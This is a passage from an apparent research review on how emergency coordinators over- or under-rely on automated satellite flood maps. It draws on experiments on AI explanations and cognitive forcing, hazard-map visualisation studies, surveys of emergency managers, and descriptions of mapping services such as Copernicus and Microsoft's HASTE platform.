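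Even so, people with both additions judged 66.9 per cent of the cars correctly, compared with 61.8 per cent for people with neither. Always following the AI would have scored 75 per cent. Across all the groups, people rejected correct advice in about 21 per cent of decisions and accepted wrong advice in about 15 per cent, so under-reliance was the more common mistake. A display that leads people to follow the AI more often therefore improves their judgements of used cars.

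The effect of showing the separate verdicts came entirely from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. For those cars, acceptance of right advice rose from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, but the share of errors that people caught fell from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Showing conflicting verdicts changed almost nothing. People treated agreement as confirmation, even though Mishra and colleagues had picked the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted.

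The AI's 75 per cent reliability is close to that of a blank on the map in the dense district, where the earlier calculation gave a 24 per cent chance of flooding. Suppose the district has 100 blank blocks, 24 of them flooded, and a coordinator responds to agreement between data sources as the car buyers did. Without the separate verdicts, the coordinator would question 9 of the 24 flooded blocks and 22 of the 76 dry ones. With them, the coordinator would question 6 flooded blocks and 15 dry ones. Showing the verdicts would therefore avoid seven unnecessary checks but leave three more flooded blocks unquestioned. This would do more harm than good if missing a flooded block is more than about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary check, which it surely is when people live there.

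Agreement can be misleading on flood maps for the same reason as in the experiment, where both verdicts on a car came from the same AI model and could share its mistakes. The Copernicus service's three algorithms all use the same new radar image, so if floodwater leaves a street looking bright, all three can classify it as dry. A coordinator might mistake their agreement for three independent opinions.

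Other recent experiments also found that explanations can increase acceptance of bad advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased reliance without improving accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower, which would be a separate problem in a control room.

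The form of the explanation may matter. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested AI advice on tutoring decisions and found that written reasoning increased over-reliance, accounting for 8.6 per cent of the variation left after the other measured factors (partial eta squared = 0.086). Highlighting the relevant passage had no detectable effect. A heat map on a flood image is more like highlighting than written reasoning, so it may not increase over-reliance either. But *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of experiments, notes that heat maps increased trust and reliance in complex visual tasks, and flood mapping is a complex visual task.

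*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, by contrast, found a strong positive association between explanations and accuracy when people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. However, the study scored the majority vote on each question, and a vote can cancel out individual mistakes. A coordinator usually decides alone or with a couple of colleagues looking at the same screen.

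### Better scores from more agreement

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). On average, people given AI advice with explanations outscored people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, and outscored people given the advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations.

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.52 means that a random person from the better group outscores a random person from the other group about 64 per cent of the time. With a gain of 0.09, this happens 52 or 53 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's advice rather than the explanation.

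The true gain may be even smaller. The effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in studies with a high risk. Explanations that show which inputs mattered, such as heat maps, had an average effect of 0.11. Counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, had an effect of about zero. The differences between types were small enough to be due to chance, so Haag provides no evidence that simply choosing another type would improve the result.

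These scores measure how well people performed, and performance can improve without anyone noticing more errors. Suppose an AI is right in a share p of cases, and an explanation makes people accept its advice a percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy then changes by

a × p − a × (1 − p) = a × (2p − 1)

When p is 75 per cent and a is 5, accuracy rises by 2.5 points. In the western district, where forty emergency calls are waiting, the earlier calculation put the chance of flooding at 74 per cent even though the map is blank there. The map's "dry" is right only 26 per cent of the time in that district, so the same explanation would lower accuracy by 2.4 points. An explanation can therefore improve accuracy on average but reduce it in the district where the coordinator most needs to doubt the map.

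### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced over-reliance with cognitive forcing, which makes people do some of their own thinking before they accept the AI's answer, for example by asking for their judgement before showing them the advice. This takes people more effort. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, separates methods that push people towards the evidence, such as cognitive forcing, from methods that try to help them understand the AI.

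*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* suggests why it should matter whether people form their own view before they see an AI's answer. The answer gives them a hypothesis, and they then tend to look for evidence that fits it. A tidy explanation can strengthen this effect by presenting the model's framing of the problem, especially when people are short of time. Someone who has already formed a view can compare the answer with it.

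Before opening the map, the coordinator could take two minutes to list the districts likely to have flooded, using the river gauges, the terrain and the calls. The western district would be on the list, so the coordinator would see a contradiction when the map showed nothing there. Without the list, the blank area would go unnoticed. The car buyers ignored contradictions between two outputs from a machine, but people may find it harder to ignore a conflict with something they have just written down. Nobody seems to have tested this with flood maps.

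The list could also cause under-reliance. A coordinator who has already decided that the eastern farmland is flooded might dismiss a blank there, even though it is good evidence that the land is dry. Tests of forcing should therefore measure both over-reliance and under-reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured both in AI-assisted writing, by recording how often people missed errors and how often they doubted correct work. One of its methods, called Assumptions, improved accuracy, but the benefit wasn't uniform once the analysis accounted for differences between participants. Methods that help office workers edit a draft also may not help a coordinator fourteen hours into a shift.

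Explanations might also be useful if people have time to assess them critically, though time is short in a flood. Domfeh and Dancy report that when Rastogi's group combined explanations with extra time for low-confidence cases, people became less attached to the AI's first answer and more accurate.

Warnings take less effort than either method. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. But Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it was fallible. A general warning also doesn't help the coordinator decide which blank to question. A warning that the map cannot detect water between buildings would at least direct attention to the town.

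### Making the map cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check. This could reconcile their result with Bansal's. People have good reason to skip checking when it takes nearly as much effort as doing the task unaided, and the explanation then mostly reassures them. They have much less reason to skip it when the explanation lets them quickly confirm or reject the answer.

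The used-car experiment fits this account. Mishra and colleagues point out that the separate verdicts and written reasons described how the AI had reached its answer but added no new facts about the car. They also cite earlier work in which people who could see how a model reached its prediction were less likely to notice its large errors, because they were studying its reasoning instead of the case.

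A band-contribution chart, which shows how much each data source contributed to the model's prediction, has the same weakness. It takes seconds to read, but if the model receives the same data for a flooded street and the dry one next to it, their charts are identical too. However carefully the coordinator studies the chart, the chance that a blank block is flooded remains 24 per cent.

The chart could help in a narrower case, when a "dry" result rests mainly on visible light under thick cloud. A specialist would distrust that result, but a coordinator without that training might see only three coloured bars. Mishra and colleagues suggest telling people what a conflict between sources means for the system's reliability, and showing the separate results only when they conflict. On a flood map, a plain message such as "cloud hid this area, treat as unobserved" would replace the bars. The warning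 would be useful only if conflicts predict errors, which developers can test on past floods before involving responders.

**A street photograph** from the same block is different because it adds an observation that the model never had. The coordinator doesn't need to understand radar to see water halfway up a car door. Suppose that a recent photograph from a flooded block shows water 80 per cent of the time, and that one from a dry block appears to show floodwater 2 per cent of the time, perhaps because somebody has posted an old picture. For a blank block with a 24 per cent chance of flooding, a photograph with water raises the chance to 93 per cent:

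0.24 × 0.80 / (0.24 × 0.80 + 0.76 × 0.02) = 0.93

A photograph without water lowers it to 6 per cent, close to the 4 per cent for a blank over the farmland.

These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on the first one. People often take photographs from where they can stand, which may be the dry end of a flooded street. If only 30 per cent of photographs from flooded blocks showed water, a photograph without water would still leave an 18 per cent chance that the block was flooded. When the photograph was taken matters just as much, since a picture from midnight is of little use if the river came over its bank at three. A control room can get more useful photographs by asking callers to photograph the street outside their front door and send the picture straight away.

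The photograph also has to reach someone who wouldn't ask for it. If it opens only when the coordinator clicks on a block, it will help with blocks that already look doubtful, which may never include the western district. Software could instead show recent photographs beside the most populated blank blocks as soon as the map opens. At 20 seconds each, thirty photographs would take ten minutes, and a colleague could go through them while the first boats head to the marked water.

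## Experiments on how people read hazard boundaries and uncertainty on maps

Photographs of blocks left blank on the map help only if someone in the control room doubts that those blocks are dry, and the way the map's edges are drawn may remove that doubt. A flood extent map ends in a sharp line, with blue on one side and an ordinary street plan on the other. The line sometimes follows the water's edge, but elsewhere it marks where a model's score fell below a cut-off or where the exclusion mask begins, as it does around the western district. If people assume that the area beyond any sharp line is safe, they will make the same mistake whether a surveyor or an algorithm drew it. This worry arose over Japan's tsunami hazard maps after the 2011 disaster.

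### The hurricane cone

Much of the evidence comes from hurricane forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a "cone of uncertainty", which starts at the storm's present position and widens along its expected path because forecasters are less sure where the storm will be further ahead. They set the width from five years of past forecasts, so that the storm's centre should stay inside about 66 per cent of the time. The cone does not show the storm's size. Places outside it can also be in danger, because the centre sometimes leaves the cone and the wind reaches well beyond the centre.

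Ruginski and colleagues (2016) showed each person one of five hurricane forecast displays and asked how much damage the storm would do at a marked place. The displays were a cone with a centre line, a cone without one, a cone shaded to show where the storm was more likely to go, a single line, and a set of possible tracks. People who saw any of the cones expected more damage at the centre late in the forecast than early, while people who saw the set of tracks expected less. Shading the cone didn't prevent this misreading, perhaps because the shaded cone also widened.

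Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, tested storm size and wind speed separately because "damage" could mean a bigger storm or a stronger one. They gave 179 students a map showing an oil rig and either a cone or a set of tracks. The students had to assume the storm hit the rig and pick the storm's size or wind speed on arrival from a nine-step scale. Neither display gave any reason to expect the size or wind speed to change.

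At the centre of the forecast, students who saw the cone raised their estimates of the storm's size by 0.69 of a step more than students who saw the tracks, and their estimates of its wind speed by 0.85 of a step more. Afterwards, 70 per cent of the cone group agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39 per cent of the track group.

The experiment by Padilla and colleagues is better evidence about the cone's width than about its edge. They put rigs on both sides of the border, but participants had to assume the rig was hit, so they could not answer that a rig outside the cone was safe. The analysis also fitted a straight line to distance, which would hide a sudden drop at the border.

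### Many lines instead of one

A set of tracks has no outer border to misread, but it causes other errors. The tracks are sparser farther from the centre, and students seem to have read this as a weakening storm. Their estimates of wind speed fell by about 1.2 steps over 300 kilometres, twice as much as with the cone.

People also gave too much weight to single tracks. In a second experiment, Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students pairs of rigs about 100 kilometres apart and asked which would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the centre. Students chose the farther rig in 304 of 688 trials when it lay on a track, and in 12 of 688 when the nearer rig did. In a third experiment, 35 students could also answer "equal damage". In trials where they still picked a rig, they chose the farther one in 238 of 420 when a track ran through it, and in 1 of 481 when none did.

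The tracks are only a sample of the routes the storm could take, so a rig between two tracks may be in as much danger as a rig on one. A flood forecast drawn as twenty possible shorelines would probably mislead readers in the same way, because a house that one shoreline happened to cross would look in more danger than a house closer to the river with no line through it.

### Bands, gradients and blur

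In a 2016 wildfire study led by Lisa Cheong, participants saw the fire risk to a house as text or on one of five kinds of map, then chose to stay or leave, with payments that depended on the result. When they had enough time, the display made little difference. Under time pressure, they did best with a map that gave each level of risk a distinct hue, while text and a simplified boundary were among the worst. This is the most direct evidence against showing a single line to people who must decide quickly, although the best map also had sharp edges between its colours.

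*Transparent Risks* (Matzen, Howell and colleagues, 2024) reports three larger variations on the task, without the time pressure. Participants earned 5 cents for a correct decision, and lost 2 for leaving and 10 for staying in a house that burned. If p is the chance that the house burns, leaving earns 5p − 2 on average and staying earns 5(1 − p) − 10p, so leaving earns more when p is above 35 per cent. The finest risk bands were ten percentage points wide, so in practice the better choice was to leave from 40 per cent upwards.

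On maps with wide bands, people were less likely to leave if the house lay near a band's outer edge, so they didn't treat everything inside a line as alike. People who saw only words, such as "10 to 40 per cent", couldn't make this adjustment and seem to have acted on the top of the range, so more of them left. Words don't always have this effect. In an earlier wildfire experiment that Matzen and colleagues describe, more people left when they saw the probability as a grid of icons than when they read it as a frequency.

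The most surprising result came from transparent maps, where the colour fades as the risk falls. When these maps had narrow bands, fewer people left than with other displays, even at a risk of 50 to 60 per cent, when staying was clearly the wrong choice. Changing the colour from blue to orange didn't help. Somewhat more people left when black borders were added, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Matzen and colleagues couldn't explain the effect, and the 2016 study had found that slightly more people left with transparent maps than with coloured ones.

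They also removed the contour lines from a graded map, leaving a smooth gradient. Significantly fewer people then left when the bands had been wide and the risk was 40 to 70 per cent. This is the opposite of what we would expect if lines give false security. With narrower bands, the difference was too small to be sure of. People may need the line to notice that they are inside a danger zone. But every house in these experiments had at least a 10 per cent risk, so none stood beyond the outermost line, where the coordinator's problem lies.

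*Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* tested 81 people near a volcano in New Zealand. They made more risk-averse decisions under pressure when the map showed zones graded from low to high hazard than when it outlined each hazard separately. They also looked at the graded maps less, so their extra caution didn't come from closer study of the map, and some of it could have been in places that didn't need it.

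In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026) showed 161 online participants maps of US states on subjects such as housing and crime. Half saw crisp circles, and half saw circles whose edges were more blurred where the figures were less certain. The odds of a higher trust rating were 63 per cent lower for the blurred maps. Trust fell further as uncertainty rose, but maps on which most states had low uncertainty didn't differ significantly in trust from crisp ones. Participants rated the blurred maps lower mainly on words like "accurate" and "error-free", and hardly at all on "honest" and "fair".

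Lower trust is appropriate when a map is unreliable, and here trust at least moved in the right direction. But participants rated each map as a whole, so the ratings can't show whether blur helps the coordinator trust the farmland and doubt the town on the same screen, as the job requires. Blur based on the model's own scores would also leave a crisp edge around a street that the model had missed with high confidence.

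### Flood maps and flood photographs

Recent experiments with flood maps mostly ask about property. In *The Influence of Information Source and Modality on Flood Risk Perception*, Dinesh, Dabiri and Behzadan (2025, Winter Simulation Conference) assigned 796 online participants to one of five kinds of picture. These were flood maps from the US emergency agency FEMA, the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, and the non-profit Climate Central, a plain Google map, and photographs of real floods. Each person saw two pictures and said how severe the risk seemed and how likely they were to buy or rent there, get insurance or take precautions.

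Photographs made the flood risk seem more severe than the NOAA and Climate Central flood maps did, and more severe than a Google map with no flood information. The flood maps didn't make the risk seem significantly more severe than the Google map did. None of the pictures changed stated intentions overall.

Women, people over 55 and people without a bachelor's degree did respond, and were less willing to buy a home after seeing photographs than after seeing some or all of the maps. Only about 33 people across all five groups were over 55, so the result for that age group is fragile. Nearly 95 per cent of the sample reported experience of floods, a share high enough to raise doubts about how carefully people answered. Stated willingness to buy a home is also weak evidence about how responders would decide where to send boats. Still, the study suggests that street photographs may add alarm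 as well as information. A vivid picture of one street could lead responders to send a boat there instead of to a worse street that nobody photographed.

In *On framing flood risk communications through maps*, Yousaf, Seenath and Speight (2025) asked residents of the UK and Pakistan what they would pay for homes in a coastal town. Forty people per country saw each version of the information. One version had no flood information, and the other four showed the same risk zones in blue, in blue with confidence levels, in red with confidence levels, or as a table. In all four formats, people offered less for homes in any marked zone, including the zone with less than a 0.1 per cent chance of flooding each year.

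Being inside the outermost zone seems to have influenced people even where the risk was tiny. This is how the sharp-line effect works inside the boundary, where it makes people too cautious. Printing confidence levels on the map didn't remove it. *Decision-making under flood predictions* (2025) likewise reports that people ignored the uncertainty of flood predictions when making property decisions, possibly because they couldn't perceive it.

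An older experiment gave participants the task most like an emergency responder's. *Evaluating the impact of visualization of risk upon emergency route-planning* (Cheong, Kinkeldey and colleagues, 2019) had 58 students plan routes for delivering supplies through a flooded city. Each student planned 48 routes, eight for each of six ways of showing the risk that a road was blocked, and earned 20 cents for every route that turned out to be open.

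| How the map showed risk | Average risk of a blocked route | Median planning time | Routes blocked, out of 464 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shades of red | 49.5% | 16.6 s | 217 |
| Shades of blue | 48.4% | 15.4 s | 238 |
| Blue circles | 49.4% | 18.3 s | 220 |
| Red "sketchy" lines | 47.7% | 18.8 s | 225 |
| Red warning signs | 47.3% | 19.6 s | 218 |
| Blue stripes | 46.5% | 21.2 s | 234 |

Students liked the two sets of shades best and planned fastest with them, but chose safer routes with the stripes. Cheong and colleagues suggest that people look more closely at a map that takes more effort to read. That is plausible, but the six designs they compared also differed in other ways.

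The number of routes actually blocked didn't differ significantly between displays. The safest display lowered the risk of a blocked route by three percentage points compared with the riskiest, which should mean about 14 fewer blocked routes in 464. Chance alone produces differences of that size, and here the stripes had more blocked routes than the red shades. An emergency service that judged map designs by one season's results could easily choose the wrong one.

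The stripes are also more like hatching, a common suggestion for marking unobserved areas, than the other displays are. But the stripes showed a higher risk of flooding, whereas hatching over the western district would mean that the satellite couldn't detect whether it was flooded. A coordinator might read the hatching as "flooded", "dry" or "not our concern", so a useful test would ask people where they'd send the drone, not whether they noticed or liked the hatching.

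### The case for a sharp line

A dispatcher either sends a boat or doesn't, so someone has to turn a probability such as 24 per cent into a yes or a no. If the map has no line, a tired person will draw one by eye, differently each time. A line also gives two people on a radio the same reference. It makes the map faster to read too, at least when simple colours are compared with textures, and in the volcano study, early-stage hazard maps with more uncertainty took more mental effort.

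The saving in time is small, however. In the route experiment it was about five seconds per route between the red shades and the stripes, and five seconds is a low price for three more deliveries in every hundred. The better argument is the need for a decision, and it supports a line only if the line falls where the decision changes. Suppose that failing to send a boat to a flooded block does B units of harm and that a wasted trip does C. Sending the boat is right when

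p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If a missed block is four times as bad as a wasted trip, the threshold for sending help is a 20 per cent chance of flooding. That justifies sending help to blank blocks in the dense district, where the chance is 24 per cent, but not to blank farmland, where it is 4 per cent. Drawing the map's line at a score of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad, which few people involved in a rescue would accept.

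p has to reflect the map's recall in each kind of place, so moving the cut-off on the model's own score wouldn't be enough. Different decisions also need different thresholds, since an ambulance should avoid a road at a much lower chance of flooding than would justify sending a boat. A workable display might use a few clearly separated colours, each tied to an action, including one for "not observed, check first". That fits the 2016 result for distinct hues under time pressure, but these experiments didn't test such a map.

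### Students, online workers and duty officers

The participants in these experiments were students, online workers and local residents. Only 3 per cent of the Utah students had been through a hurricane, and the route experiment deliberately excluded geography students. None of the experiments varied whether participants thought a person or a computer had drawn the map. The misreadings seem to come from the shapes on the screen, so there is little reason to expect people to read automated maps more accurately.

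Training might help, since a duty officer who knows how forecasters make the cone shouldn't mistake its width for the size of the storm. But Padilla and colleagues cite research in which even trained experts misread error bars, a much simpler display. They also describe work on weather maps in which the task determined where people looked, and the most eye-catching features then determined what they took in. If the same holds here, training might get an officer to look at the western district, but a bold blue edge there could still dominate what the officer takes in.

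People learn less reliably from experience than from training. In one part of the route experiment, fewer than twenty routes with a 70 to 80 per cent risk of blockage were by chance blocked only 30 to 40 per cent of the time, so the students who chose them would have had reason to think they had chosen well. Officers could be misled in the same way over a career. If an officer left one blank district without a boat in each of three floods, and each district had a 24 per cent chance of being under water, the chance that all three were dry would be 0.76³, or 44 per cent. Nearly half of the officers who did this would see nothing go wrong.

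## Surveys and interviews: what emergency managers say about trusting such maps

Most emergency managers express caution when researchers ask them about AI. The questions are usually about AI in general, and the answers are often about chatbots, so they are indirect evidence of how a coordinator would treat a flood map.

Greenberg and Anderson (2026), in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, report on workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held in the United States between December 2025 and March 2026. The 49 participants came from 37 government, non-profit, intergovernmental and academic organisations. Many doubted the accuracy of current models and worried that AI would erode the human knowledge and experience their profession depends on.

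Officials also wanted to use AI, and someone who voices doubts about a tool in a workshop may still be keen to have it. Officials most often named situational awareness, meaning a clear picture of what is happening, as their hardest task, and participants saw the most promise in using AI to predict a disaster's effects and support decisions. Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 American professionals for *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management* and collected 136 distinct uses for AI, more than four per person.

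Aspen Digital's workshop participants already used AI, mostly large language models, for research, note-taking and summaries. Some feared that less experienced staff would miss the models' errors. One jurisdiction had a "trust but verify" approach, in which an experienced planner checked a language model's assessment of emergency plans. None of the main workshop questions mentioned hazard maps.

The Markle Foundation launched the project to advance useful AI in emergency management, and participants were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Their enthusiasm is therefore weaker evidence of what the profession thinks, while their doubts are somewhat stronger evidence.

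### Field crews come first

Gilga, Hochwarter and colleagues (2025), in *Legal and ethical considerations for demand-driven data collection and AI-based analysis*, asked directly about floods in five workshops and three surveys with 104 people from Germany's Federal Agency for Technical Relief, the Bavarian Red Cross, Johanniter Austria and the Red Cross in Salzburg, and in three smaller focus groups. The background was the 2021 Ahr valley flood, which they call Germany's most severe flood disaster in six decades. They sought technically feasible requirements but don't report how many people supported each one.

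These services normally rely on reports from their own crews, which reach the control room by phone, radio, email or word of mouth. The reports start only when a crew arrives, which can take hours. A satellite map is most useful during that wait, when the control room has the least information to check it against.

The responders wanted satellite and social media data within three hours of asking for it. At the start of a flood they cared most about speed, and accuracy became more important as the situation grew clearer. They wanted every item to show its source and time so they could verify it, and they wanted to be told immediately when a source failed to supply data. They also wanted to compare the flooded area with existing flood-risk maps.

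The automatic Copernicus map meets some of these requirements only in part.

| What responders asked for | What the Copernicus map gives them |
|---|---|
| Data within three hours of a request | The newest map at once, but possibly from an old image |
| Notice of missing data | A separate mask layer, which a user has to open |
| Passable roads | Poor detection on narrow roads between buildings |
| Affected buildings in detail | Pixels 20 metres wide, with dense towns masked |

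The age of the image matters more than the three-hour limit suggests. If a satellite passes every 24 hours and each map takes five hours to produce, the newest map shows the flood as it was between 5 and 29 hours ago, or 17 hours ago on average. With a pass every three days, the average is 41 hours. A service could therefore answer every request within seconds and still send a map nearly two days old, so users need the time printed on the map.

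Gilga and colleagues also report that both unusually heavy social media activity and complete silence can be warning signs. A silent district may have lost power or its phone network. Responders who already treat silence on social media as a warning sign might learn to treat a blank area on a flood map the same way, if the map showed that the satellite couldn't observe the area.

The requirements do not include a confidence score. The argument that operators must be able to judge how certain a result is and know its blind spots comes from a separate ethical analysis, which drew on an ethics board, two workshops with scientists and responders, and four interviews with specialists in technology assessment. The study is therefore weak evidence that responders themselves are asking for uncertainty layers.

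The ethical analysis warns about a different kind of over-reliance from following a wrong map. Services could come to depend on the AI and then cope badly when it is unavailable. Gilga and colleagues think this may not be a problem for many years.

Responders also value local knowledge. *Designing user-centered decision support systems for climate disasters* (Hillin, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of rescue responders and members of the public about the information they rely on in floods and what would help them next time. The researchers concluded from the written answers that local input is crucial for improving detailed models of flood risk. For example, residents may know which underpass fills first, which neither a radar image nor a crew from another region can show.

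### What would make responders reject a map?

Responders in these studies were not asked what would make them discard a map during a flood. The German and Austrian requirements suggest that likely reasons include the map arriving too late, lacking a date or source, or contradicting the crews. But people often use tools that lack features they have asked for, so an officer who wants every map to show its time may still use an undated one if no other is available.

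Greenberg and Anderson give an example of this with language models. Some participants used the models through personal accounts, without their organisation's approval, and didn't fully understand how the companies stored their data. They kept using the models, but entered only public information for this reason.

### Explanations or a record of past accuracy

Most of the American emergency managers who took part in workshops for the Virginia Tech case study *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) were cautious about trusting AI. They cited bias, poor transparency and the "black box" that hides how a system reaches its decisions. They wanted AI to supplement human judgement when lives are at stake, and never replace it.

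The way organisers frame a workshop can encourage answers like this one, which sounds like a request for explanations. Virginia Tech's *AI in Hazard Mitigation and Emergency Preparedness Workshop* (2024) brought 30 emergency managers to Arlington, Virginia, for a day that August. According to Virginia Tech's *Can AI tools help in an emergency?* (2024), one of the workshop's goals was to learn how to design AI tools for transparency, accountability and justice. People at a workshop with that goal will naturally talk about transparency.

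Aspen Digital asked a more open question: what matters most when deciding whether to adopt an AI tool? Participants named performance most often and cost second. The 14 criteria that Greenberg and Anderson list don't include explanations, and the risk of error or misuse comes eleventh. Their sample questions on performance include whether a tool has worked well in the real world or only in simulations, and whether the vendor is open about its shortcomings.

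Respondents preferred a record of past accuracy to explanations, but they were answering questions about buying a tool. A manager choosing between two products needs to know how often each has been right, but an officer looking at one blank district may need to know why it is blank. Nobody seems to have asked responders to choose between an explanation and an accuracy record for the same map.

The performance record is also hard to get. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) found that emergency managers buy AI products with little standardised information about how the products perform in real work. For flood maps, the record would also need a separate recall figure for towns, because recall can be high overall but low in towns.

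### The European academies' review

SAPEA, which brings together Europe's science academies to advise the European Commission, reviewed the wider evidence in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025). The report concludes that people need some trust in a system to use it under pressure, but that they become overconfident when their trust exceeds what the system can do. It attributes overconfidence to users not understanding whether a model suits the task, how uncertain its output is, or whether they can reverse the suggested action, rather than to a shortage of explanations.

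SAPEA therefore recommends that response teams get confidence bands, cues for when not to use a system, and a clear way to overrule it. One such cue would be a note that the satellite can't detect water between buildings. This advice is consistent with the experiments in which explanations made people accept wrong answers more often.

The basis for the advice is thin, however. A working group of eight experts produced the review in less than six months and consulted 17 outside experts on a draft. The group calls the evidence on whether analysts, incident managers and field teams adopt AI "relatively sparse", and it fills the gaps with research on automation and medicine. For example, the finding that less experienced people agree with AI suggestions faster and more often comes from medicine. SAPEA cites no study for its statement on the causes of overconfidence, and it adapted its recommendations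 largely from general EU principles on trustworthy AI.

The review also draws on work by Mosier, Skitka and Buçinca, so it does not independently confirm their experiments. It is best read as expert opinion on what to test with responders.

### Caution in workshops and deference in experiments

In surveys, emergency managers say they are wary of AI, which suggests that they may ignore good maps, while in experiments, Skitka's students followed most of their automated aid's wrong instructions. These findings seem to conflict, but caution is under-reliance only if it leads someone to reject a correct map. An emergency manager is right to doubt a map that is blank over a dense town.

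Experiments and surveys also measure different things. Suppose officers make 100 decisions about sending help to a district, with an automated map on the screen for 20 of them. The map is wrong in 5 of those 20, and in 3 of the 5 the officer follows it despite having a practical way to check. An experimenter who gave everyone the map would report that people followed wrong advice 60 per cent of the time. A survey would find that most decisions involved no such map. Both findings would be correct, and over-reliance would affect 3 of the 100 decisions.

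An officer who has little trust in a hazard map may still rely on it completely. Suppose two districts are equally likely to need the only free boat, and the officer thinks the map picks the right one 60 per cent of the time. Without other information, the officer's best choice is to follow the map every time, because the boat can go to only one district. This is over-reliance only if the officer has other information to use, such as forty waiting calls.

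The checks described in workshops may also be missing during an emergency. "Trust but verify" requires an experienced person to do the checking, and Greenberg and Anderson cite figures showing that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee. Field crews may not have arrived yet. SAPEA cites a study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which British health workers said their workload had forced them to abandon their scepticism about technology and accept help from AI. The study concerns adopting AI rather than following its wrong outputs, but it shows that people can set aside their stated doubts under pressure.

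An automated flood map looks like any other map, so an officer who has doubts about AI may not think to apply them. Someone who would check every sentence from a chatbot may not think of a blue area on a street plan as an algorithm's output, especially on a printout. It is also easier to doubt an area the map has marked than one it has left blank.

Even so, the surveys are a reason not to assume that over-reliance is widespread. Doubts have the most effect before a flood, when they can lead managers to reject a system, demand a trial or require a second check, so that officers face a wrong map alone less often. Greenberg and Anderson, citing research from Virginia Tech, report that emergency managers are less likely than the general public to use AI to make decisions. Over-reliance would be widespread only if services often used automated maps and neglected their other sources, but the German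 and Austrian responders still relied first on their crews.

What one officer says is much weaker evidence about what that officer would do. Suppose half of all officers would follow a wrong map despite having a check available. If 60 per cent of them express caution about AI, compared with 80 per cent of those who would check, then hearing an officer express caution lowers the chance that he or she would follow the map from 50 to 43 per cent:

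0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.43

These rates are invented, but the modest shift fits King's finding that stated trust explained only about a tenth of the variation in people's choices.

A training exercise could test whether responders who say they are cautious about maps act that way. Gilga and colleagues surveyed eleven participants after two practical exercises in which responders worked with satellite and social media data. Organisers of a similar exercise could leave one flooded district blank on the map, record who questioned it, and compare the results with how cautious each responder said they were.

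## Records of mapping services in use, and the rules for using them

Emergency services already use automated maps in real disasters, and records of that use could in principle show whether responders over-rely on the maps. The published records mostly cover how suppliers make the maps and how fast they deliver them. These records are still useful to the coordinator, because some suppliers have a person examine every map before release and others release maps that nobody has examined.

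### Who checks a map before release

Copernicus runs both analyst-led and automated mapping services. In Rapid Mapping, part of what it now calls On-Demand Mapping, analysts interpret images after an authorised user requests a map. Copernicus activated Rapid Mapping for seven areas after a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck western Colombia on 10 August 2026, according to EU Space's *Earthquake causes widespread damage in Colombia*. Global Flood Monitoring, which produced the coordinator's map, combines the outputs of three algorithms by vote and releases the result without an analyst looking at it.

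Commercial suppliers publish less about their checks. ICEYE (2026), a Finnish company with its own radar satellites, announced in June that Florida's state agencies and water management districts would use three of its products. One gives early warning, one displays flood depth and extent, and one delivers "rolling updates and automated analysis" during a flood. ICEYE says that Florida agencies have used its data since Hurricane Ian in 2022 and that it has observed more than 18 floods there since then. These claims come from the supplier's own press release, which contains no information on whether an analyst looks at the updates first and no example of a decision that an agency made with them.

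*HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz et al., 2026) describes Microsoft's damage-mapping platform, which involves a person throughout. An analyst outlines some damaged buildings, some intact ones and some background on an image taken after the disaster. The software trains a small network on that single scene, runs it over the whole image, and calculates the share of pixels inside each building's outline that the network marked as damaged. One round of labelling, training and review takes one to two hours. A quicker version represents each building as a list of numbers and takes seconds to refit a simple classifier each time the analyst labels another building.

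The analyst can then draw a sample of buildings, judge them by eye, and estimate the map's precision and recall, along with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the total number damaged. The platform also labels a building "unknown" if cloud hides it. After Hurricane Melissa in 2025, that label applied to 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings around Black River in Jamaica. A coordinator would at least see from the map how much was unobserved, which the Copernicus flood layer doesn't show on its own.

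The sample check has the same weakness as the Copernicus evaluation, because the analyst usually judges the buildings from the same image the software used. Both checks will miss a house whose floors have collapsed under an intact roof. When outside researchers compared Microsoft's map of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey with ground truth for health facilities, the map showed only 43 per cent of the damaged facilities as damaged.

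### Two damage maps of one Venezuelan town

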